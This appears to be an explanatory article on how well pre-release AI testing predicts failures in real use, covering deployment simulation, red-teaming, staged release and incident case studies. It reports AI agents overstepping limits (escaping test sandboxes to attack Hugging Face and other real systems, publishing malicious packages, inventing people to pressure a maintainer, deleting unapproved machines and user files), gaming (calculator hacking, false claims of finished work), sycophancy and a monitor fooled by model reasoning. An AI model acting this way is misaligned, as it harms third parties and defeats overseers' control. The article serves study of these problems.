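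Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding something new. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release using older conversations, the automated audit found this behaviour, which was not on the list. They conclude that the audit would have found it before release. So replaying ordinary conversations can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. But this is only one behaviour, it is fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

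The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour would occur more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. The audit of real conversations found no new kind. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, and would almost certainly appear at least 10 times. The conclusion that the prediction held therefore assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears 10 times, and the only evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking.

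Simulation cannot reliably detect failures much rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's announcement. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. They also recommend keeping red-teaming and other targeted tests for very rare failures.

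### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than in production. To separate these errors, the researchers ran a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued the openings of its own real conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for GPT-5.4's failure rate on openings from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate on openings from its own. Then

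```
forecast / outcome  =  [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ]  ×  [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / outcome ]
```

The model and its surroundings are the same in the numerator and denominator of the first fraction, so only the openings can make it differ from 1. In the second fraction, the openings come from the same traffic, so a difference from 1 points to the surroundings. Apart from chance, these differences reflect the two errors described at the beginning, the wrong mixture of inputs and the wrong system, which can cancel each other out here too.

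The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from surroundings that didn't match production. If they had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause of the mismatch was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed.

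This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. It also fits the idea that recent traffic is a good guide to future traffic. However, each of these models replaced a similar one after only a few months. The researchers warn that the results don't show how well the method would work for a model with an entirely new capability, which might attract different users and attackers.

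Williams and colleagues also compared weekly failure rates within the deployments of the earlier models. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, which may have caused some of the weekly variation.

A single forecast therefore tries to predict something that keeps changing, and part of the difference between two models may have nothing to do with the models. The researchers had drawn their conversation openings from a long period to get a broad sample, but they now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

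### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI first published such a forecast in the GPT-5.4 system card. Its harassment estimate, mentioned earlier, amounts to 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 in production. If both figures use the same definition, the published forecast was about a quarter too low. The revised forecast of 36.5 was further off, although the revision improved the results overall.

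In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It described the method as "still experimental" and warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, was the first chance to report how accurate the GPT-5.5 forecasts had been. But OpenAI considered a fair check infeasible because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority for future cards.

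OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, although it expected Sol to produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 is therefore probably due to a change in measurement. A developer that improves its forecasting method with every release can't find out how good each version was unless it also runs the old version on the new data.

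The GPT-5.6 card reports typical errors of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive and similar behaviour. OpenAI obtained these figures by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, so they measure only how well the simulation reproduces production, not how accurately it forecasts a new model's behaviour. Changes in what users write also affect the accuracy of a forecast for a new model.

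To reduce the effect of the simulation's biases, OpenAI compared a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5. It predicted that Sol would produce about 40 percent more disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and about 30 percent fewer false claims to have completed work. It found no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10 percent of the time, and did not correct for testing many kinds of failure. If 20 rates had stayed the same, about two would still be counted as significant changes, so some of the predicted changes may not be real.

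### Coding agents and simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers, and the original state of those files and computers may no longer exist. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used the imitated tools described earlier. Giving the simulator aids such as a copy of the code raised the realism win rate from 11.6 to 49.5 percent. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits added up. The original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, because it then contains few matching tool calls to copy. The conditions were also favourable, since all 120,000 sessions had a complete record of the code and the team had tuned the simulator's instructions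 over eight rounds.

A replay that looks real may still produce the wrong failure rates, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions. The replays had similar rates of misbehaviour to the real sessions, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the rates agreed "just about, within error bars".

OpenAI used these tools to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, almost always in minor ways. Serious cases made up 0.01 percent for both models. OpenAI counts a case as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking and disabling a monitoring system.

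The simulation predicted that serious cases would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees using Sol. In one case, Sol had permission to delete three virtual machines but could not find them. It chose three others without asking, and later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work.

This is a second check of a forecast against real use, and the forecast passed. It is weaker evidence than the GPT-5.4 study, because some of the openings came from employees who were already using an earlier version of Sol. The simulation was also less convincing. A judge based on Sol mistook the replay for the real session in 42 percent of comparisons. Employees who use an agent for research, often at its highest effort setting, may also see different failures than customers do. OpenAI says the results are mainly evidence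 about risk inside the company.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

### Replaying public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its own traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public log from 2023 and 2024, to test whether outsiders could make similar forecasts. On average, the WildChat forecasts differed from the rates in production by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would fail more often in 63.9 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

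The comparison shows how much a more realistic Q helps, because the models, judge and method are the same and only the openings differ. Old public conversations give a rough idea of which failures are common, but they are a weak basis for deciding which of two models is safer.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study, added two older models and looked more closely at where WildChat fails. About 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure that tend to occur in longer tasks with tools, such as inventing a tool's output. This is unsurprising, since few people gave chatbots such tasks in 2023. Yet WildChat revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the same rate as in production.

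Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps the judge recognise deception. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew more for some failures, such as concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled in the companion study. This is probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

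### Do red-teaming scores predict incidents in use?

None of the red-teaming and fuzzing studies described so far compares attack success rates with the number of incidents after release. It is also unclear whether other developers have checked their forecasts as OpenAI did. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to measure how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour, which would at least show whether the WildChat results apply beyond OpenAI.

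The closest evidence about automated red-teaming comes from Sheahan and Carroll. They had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published ranking based on Petri, whose auditor model generates high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

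This close agreement is surprising because the tests use such different inputs. It could mean that models which behave well in ordinary conversations also behave well under pressure. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's average scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as going along with bad requests or making false statements, rather than the rare and serious failures it is meant to find. They don't know which explanation is right.

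A third possibility is that both scores improve with newer models, and almost any two measures of progress would then produce similar rankings. Whatever the explanation, the comparison is between Petri and replayed conversations from 2023 and 2024, not between Petri and failures that occurred in use.

In a post on models that work on long tasks, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and built adversarial tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This supports using adversarial tests to guide repairs, at least when the tests come from failures that have already happened. It is weaker evidence that test scores predict incidents, because OpenAI also rebuilt the safeguards around the model, which could also have prevented failures.

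## Why are these tests usually run outside production?

A developer could avoid many of these errors by attacking the released system, with its real filters, tools and system prompt. There are good reasons to test elsewhere, but acting on any of them makes the test less like production.

### Testing before release

An unreleased model has no production system to attack. OpenAI explains in a technical report that it evaluates models before release to measure what they can do and decide which safeguards they need. The launch depends on the results, so the tests have to come first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) likewise says that safety testing of a model comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of."

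A successful attack on a live model does the damage the test was meant to predict. If the furniture shop tried forged staff notes on its live assistant, every success would pay out real money. GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine put little at risk, but an agent that can send messages or change files can do much more harm, including to people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes several tests that the company meant to keep offline but that reached real systems. In one, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. OpenAI calls it "potentially dangerous" to replay agents' work with real tools, so it has another model imitate the tools.

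Test traffic can also disrupt a service. In July 2026, sustained activity by agents under test brought down an internal OpenAI server that supplied software packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Even if the service keeps running, test traffic distorts the records that developers use to measure real failures. Suppose a service sends a million replies a day, of which 300 are failures. If a fuzzer sends it another 50,000 queries that day, the number LLM-Fuzzer used, and half of them succeed, the 25,000 extra failures raise the measured failure rate from 0.03 to 2.4 percent. The developer can label its own test traffic and leave it out, but any test prompts it misses could end up in training data or among the conversations that a deployment simulation replays.

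### Repeatable runs without filters

A live system can change while a tester is measuring it, as OpenAI's did during the deployments Williams and colleagues studied. Outside production, a tester can rerun the same situation many times and change one detail at a time.

During a test, an internal Anthropic research model broke into a real company's application, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the same run, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

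Reruns also let testers compare models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Claude Mythos 5 began an attack on a software project in 83 percent of replays from one point in a transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Collecting these numbers on the live project would have required attacking it repeatedly.

Developers often want to test the model without its filters as well. A filter that blocks every request for help with hacking makes a capable model and an incapable one look the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore has developers switch off some filters for its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says such settings have been common practice in the field. They suit tests of what a model could do for someone who got past the filters, but the results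 are a poor estimate of what will happen in ordinary use.

### What isolation leaves out

OpenAI measured part of the difference with an evaluation of how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task, which it built after agents broke out of one of its cybersecurity tests. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the system prompt and harness from one of OpenAI's products instead of the simple prompt used in research. For example, a rate of 20 percent in the isolated runs would fall to less than 0.2 percent.

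In the earlier notation, this is a difference between h_test and h_prod for the same model and tasks. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether the harness came from ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It still shows how misleading a rate measured on a bare model can be as a forecast.

Filters and reviewers reduce the rate further. Anthropic tested its safeguards on transcripts of three of its incidents. The filters that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two. However, a developer can't estimate how many attacks get past several safeguards just by multiplying their miss rates. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks, together they miss 1 percent only if their mistakes are unrelated. Mythos 5's written reasoning led a monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated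 and the actions as harmless. Any other safeguard that relied on the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

An isolated test usually has no account enforcement either. An attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt will probably succeed within 100 attempts. If the service suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once is below 10 percent, unless the attacker opens new accounts.

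Isolated tests can also include conditions that users rarely meet. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Some tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board where they planned their attacks.

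People also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary use, such as finding a file that no longer exists. How often the same behaviour appears in production therefore depends on how common such requests are and whether the agent can give up without penalty. ExploitGym does not measure either.

### Access for outside testers

Independent researchers, by contrast, can usually reach a commercial model only through an ordinary account, so they have to test in production, with the filters on and under terms of service that may forbid attacks. A researcher who finds a serious flaw this way can lose the account or face legal action.

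In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The promise would protect researchers only when they test models from companies that have made it. The following year, Longpre and others proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, programmes at each company to receive them, and a way to pass the reports on to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. Software companies have long had similar arrangements for security bugs.

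In 2026, developers began to give a few organisations much deeper access. The nonprofits METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. Testing the model alone would not have revealed either flaw, because both were in the system around it.

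The terms of the evaluation limited what the public could learn from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR to investigate Anthropic's incidents. The agreement covers a wide range of transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would have employee-level access to internal systems. These arrangements bring outside testers much closer to production, but they depend on an invitation, and testers without one still have only ordinary accounts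 and old public chat logs.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can comply by assessing risks before release, monitoring the model afterwards and involving independent evaluators.

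The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in its voluntary 2024 guidance on generative AI that tests before release may not match the conditions in which people use a system. It recommended collecting evidence from real use as well. Neither the EU nor NIST treats a good result in an isolated test as sufficient.

### When tests reached real systems

A test stays outside production only if its isolation works. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents being tested had acted on real systems.

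| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended isolation** | No direct internet access | No internet access | Closed off from AISI's other systems, but with internet access |
| **How agents reached the internet** | Through previously unknown flaws in an internal service | Through a connection left open by mistake | AISI had given them access |
| **What they reached** | Hugging Face's production systems, another outside service and an OpenAI research cluster | Three organisations' systems, plus a fourth incident found later | A public software project and people connected with it |
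| **How the tester found out** | Alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion | Review of old transcripts | Alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began |

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym. They obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes most of this to an internal research model that it never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

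Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. A team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop it. After a server failure in early July, OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

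OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, and it found six in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

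In August, Anthropic found transcripts that the review had missed, including an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had noticed the incident for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The value of a review that finds no escapes depends on how many escapes it would have caught.

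AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to match what a human attacker would have, so they did not have to escape. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

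Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these ten runs. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so the rate was 21 percent, but the runs were not independent. One agent left messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate failures would be. Testers want repeated trials from an isolated environment, but these trials had partly merged into one.

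The overall rates also differ. Agents acted outside their limits in about 8 percent of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first review found attacks on real systems in about 0.004 percent. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests have no internet connection, whereas all of AISI's agents had one. Neither figure estimates how often customers' agents would do either.

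### Were these failures caused by the tests?

Anthropic first described its incidents, in which models treated real systems as part of the exercise, as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. If that fully explained them, the incidents would be poor evidence of how models behave in production, where nobody tells an agent that the internet is simulated.

In September, Anthropic changed its view. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but it still attacked about as often and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. According to Kumari, in AISI's follow-up Mythos 5 often continued attacking the software project even after AISI had told it that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. In the notation used earlier, b, its chance of failure when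 it thinks a situation is real, may not be much lower than a, its chance of failure when it suspects a test.

This makes the incidents better evidence that such failures can happen in production. However, the models were told to carry out a cyberattack and lacked their usual safeguards, so Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour as severe as these incidents. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In an exercise Anthropic has since built to do this, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear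 what they would do on a real network.

### Checking the isolation

All three organisations now treat isolation as something to test and monitor. OpenAI requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. AISI now requires a reason for every decision to grant internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

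Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model under test first tries to break out of the environment, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution.
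- The prompt states the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access".
- A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes outside its limits.

The rule about wording is useful because a claim that there is no internet can turn out to be false. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, a model that was told this has a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while an instruction to stay offline still applies. These measures also make the tests less realistic, and Anthropic acknowledges that testers have to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

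METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. But GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* describes another escape, which came to light in the autumn. A company called Trajectory Labs told agents never to give up on finding official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. On 20 October, about 40 of them began searching the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, for administrator logins. They later posed as its employees.

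Trajectory Labs says that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards switched on, though Epoch AI has not confirmed which models were involved. If Trajectory Labs is right, the filters that customers get did not prevent the attempts. Epoch AI's staff noticed the suspicious traffic themselves, and Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

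## What does live use reveal that tests before release miss?

Tests before release can only imitate the real mix of inputs, P, and the system's real behaviour, h_prod. Developers can measure both directly by testing on live traffic, but the system's failures may then harm real users.

### Methods that use live traffic

In *shadow running*, the new system receives a copy of each live request and answers it on the real servers. Users see only the old system's answer, and the developer compares the two. Like deployment simulation, this tests only one reply at a time, but the new system answers during the conversation instead of weeks later. If the new system is an agent, the developer has to block or simulate its tools. Otherwise, if the furniture shop ran a new assistant alongside the old one, both could pay the same refund.

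A *staged release* gives the new system to a small share of users, often called a canary group, and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to the old or the new system and compares results such as user ratings. Because both systems run at the same time, week-to-week variation in failure rates affects the two groups equally.

*Monitoring* continues after release. A judge, usually a language model, reads a sample of conversations and flags possible failures for people to check. A *bug bounty* pays outsiders to attack the system that customers use, including its filters, and report failures. But as with other red-teaming, the number of failures they find is a poor guide to how often ordinary users have problems.

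| Method | What it can detect | Who bears the risk | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Crashes, delays and bad single replies | Almost nobody, if the tools can't act | Hours to days |
| Staged release | Failures over whole conversations | The first group of users | Days to weeks |
| A/B test | Changes in whatever the developer measures | Users who get the new system | Days for common outcomes, months for rare failures |
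| Monitoring | Failures that the judge recognises | All users | As long as the system runs |
| Bug bounty | Failures that skilled people can cause | All users, until the developer fixes the flaw | Unpredictable |

### How long does a 1 percent release take?

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and a new model fails in one conversation out of 100,000. A 1 percent release serves 10,000 conversations a day. By the rule of three, it needs about 300,000 conversations, or 30 days, for a 95 percent chance that the failure appears. After ten days, the chance is 63 percent. Running the new model in shadow on all traffic would process 300,000 conversations in about seven hours, without any user seeing the failure.

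A full release would reach 300,000 conversations in seven hours. That many conversations contain three failures on average whatever the size of the release, so a smaller release does not reduce the number of failures it takes to find the problem. It does put fewer people at risk while the developer reacts. If the developer needs two days to notice the first failure and withdraw the model, a full release causes about 20 more failures in that time, compared with 0.2 for a 1 percent release.

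The failure can also appear without anyone noticing it. If p is the failure rate and d is the share of failures that users report or a monitor catches, then

```
conversations needed  ≈  3 / (p · d)
```

If users report one failure in 50 and there is no other monitoring, the 1 percent release needs 15 million conversations, which would take more than four years.

An A/B test for a rare failure is slow. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a failure has doubled from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations, the developer needs about 1.9 million conversations in each group. At 10,000 a day per group, that takes about six months.

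### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

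OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had passed every stage of review. OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, asked experienced staff to try it, checked its safety and run a small A/B test. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some staff felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B test liked it.

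The A/B test measured users' ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Since people can prefer agreeable answers, the new model may have done well in the A/B test partly because it was sycophantic.

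A larger A/B test would not have solved this problem, because more data on the same measures would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update. A large sample was already easy to collect. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a 1 percent release would have reached 5 million people. Even at one conversation each per week, they would have produced 300,000 conversations in about ten hours.

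More fuzzing would not have helped, because no judge scored responses for flattery. With a judge that did, OpenAI probably would not have needed a fuzzer. Users noticed the flattery within days, so a modest sample of ordinary conversations should have revealed it.

### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a harmless example of a behaviour nobody had measured. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" in the search at the request of a safety researcher who had seen a few odd replies. It found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent.

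The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source in its production traffic. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often per response with it as without it. A reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had favoured metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit had spread to replies without that personality.

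A fuzzer would not have searched for mentions of goblins until someone had thought of them as a problem. But OpenAI could have compared how often the old and new models used each word when answering the same ordinary prompts. A word that had nearly tripled in frequency would have stood out without a judge to score the replies.

### Faults in the production system

Between August and early September 2025, Claude gave some users worse answers because of three faults in the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

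- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code.
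- **Lost words.** In late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that prepares code to run on a chip. The most likely word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. It started an investigation late that month and did not finish correcting the routing on every platform until 18 September.

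Anthropic had released changes to canary groups first and run its usual evaluations, but neither revealed the faults. The company says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and that the evaluations were too noisy. If a fault lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points on the requests it affects, the overall rate falls by 0.08 points when 0.8 percent of requests are affected and by 1.6 points when 16 percent are. A test with 1,000 questions and an 80 percent success rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it would miss the first drop and could easily miss the second.

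The problem also affected users unevenly, which the average doesn't show, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message.

More jailbreak prompts on a correctly configured test server would not have found any of this. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests the chips processed together (the batch size) and on whether debugging tools were running. Software fuzzing might have caught it if a tester had given the same random numbers to the fast, approximate calculation and to an exact one, varied the batch size, and compared the results, much as Google's documentation suggests for arithmetic libraries. Anthropic has since switched to the exact calculation and promised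 to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

Faults that cause outright errors are much easier to notice. In July 2025, requests to one of OpenAI's models and to ChatGPT's search failed because of a bad code change. The company reversed the change within about an hour, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025).

### Claude Code in spring 2026

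In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes:

| Change | What went wrong | Dates (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default, to shorten waits | Users preferred better answers | 4 March to 7 April |
| After an hour's break, the program deleted the model's old reasoning to save money | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model forgot why it was doing things | 26 March to 10 April |
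| A new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of replies | Coding quality fell | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that less reasoning would make results slightly worse, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It had also tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in one evaluation, so more varied testing before release could have prevented the length limit failure.

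The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only after a long break, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for the company to reproduce. A fuzzer that varied the order and timing of a user's actions might have found it if it ran on the version customers had, but one that only reworded prompts would not have.

None of these changes affected people who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so an outside tester sending prompts that way would have seen nothing unusual. But the changes did affect paying Claude Code customers. Fortune (2026) reports that several cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

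### When people use the system differently

A system can also get worse for users when they start using it in ways that suit it less. In autumn 2025, public complaints about Codex increased after OpenAI released a new model for it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that an investigation found no single large fault. Part of the explanation was that more sessions relied on *compaction*. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues from there. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as compactions in a session increased. Users had also connected more outside tools.

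A test suite with fixed-length conversations would have missed this change. A fuzzer that lengthened conversations could have found the weakness, but only usage data could show that more people were encountering it.

The investigation also found slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer. The bug affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. To find such problems, OpenAI linked each user's report to the hardware that produced the answer. It also moved its employees to the same setup as customers.

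The investigation may still have missed something. The user johnzfitch claims in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to have traced another fault to a security step in the version of Codex that customers installed. By this account, the fault reached users on 1 October 2025 and nobody identified the cause until January.

In July 2026, a few users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this mostly happened when users gave Codex full access to their computers and switched off its protections. The model would try to use the setting for the user's home folder to create a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake.

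Fuzzing is well suited to finding this kind of failure. A tester can run the agent with full access on a disposable machine and compare the files before and after, so the judge is almost as reliable as a crash detector. The tester would have to include the risky settings that some customers choose, and might need many runs to see one deletion.

### Problems that tests did find

A release can disappoint users even when tests have found its faults. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that OpenAI's tests showed more factual errors than in the previous version on all six of its measures. The score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI released the update anyway, and its announcement gave no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders have clearer evidence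 of what got worse than of whether the model became less flattering.

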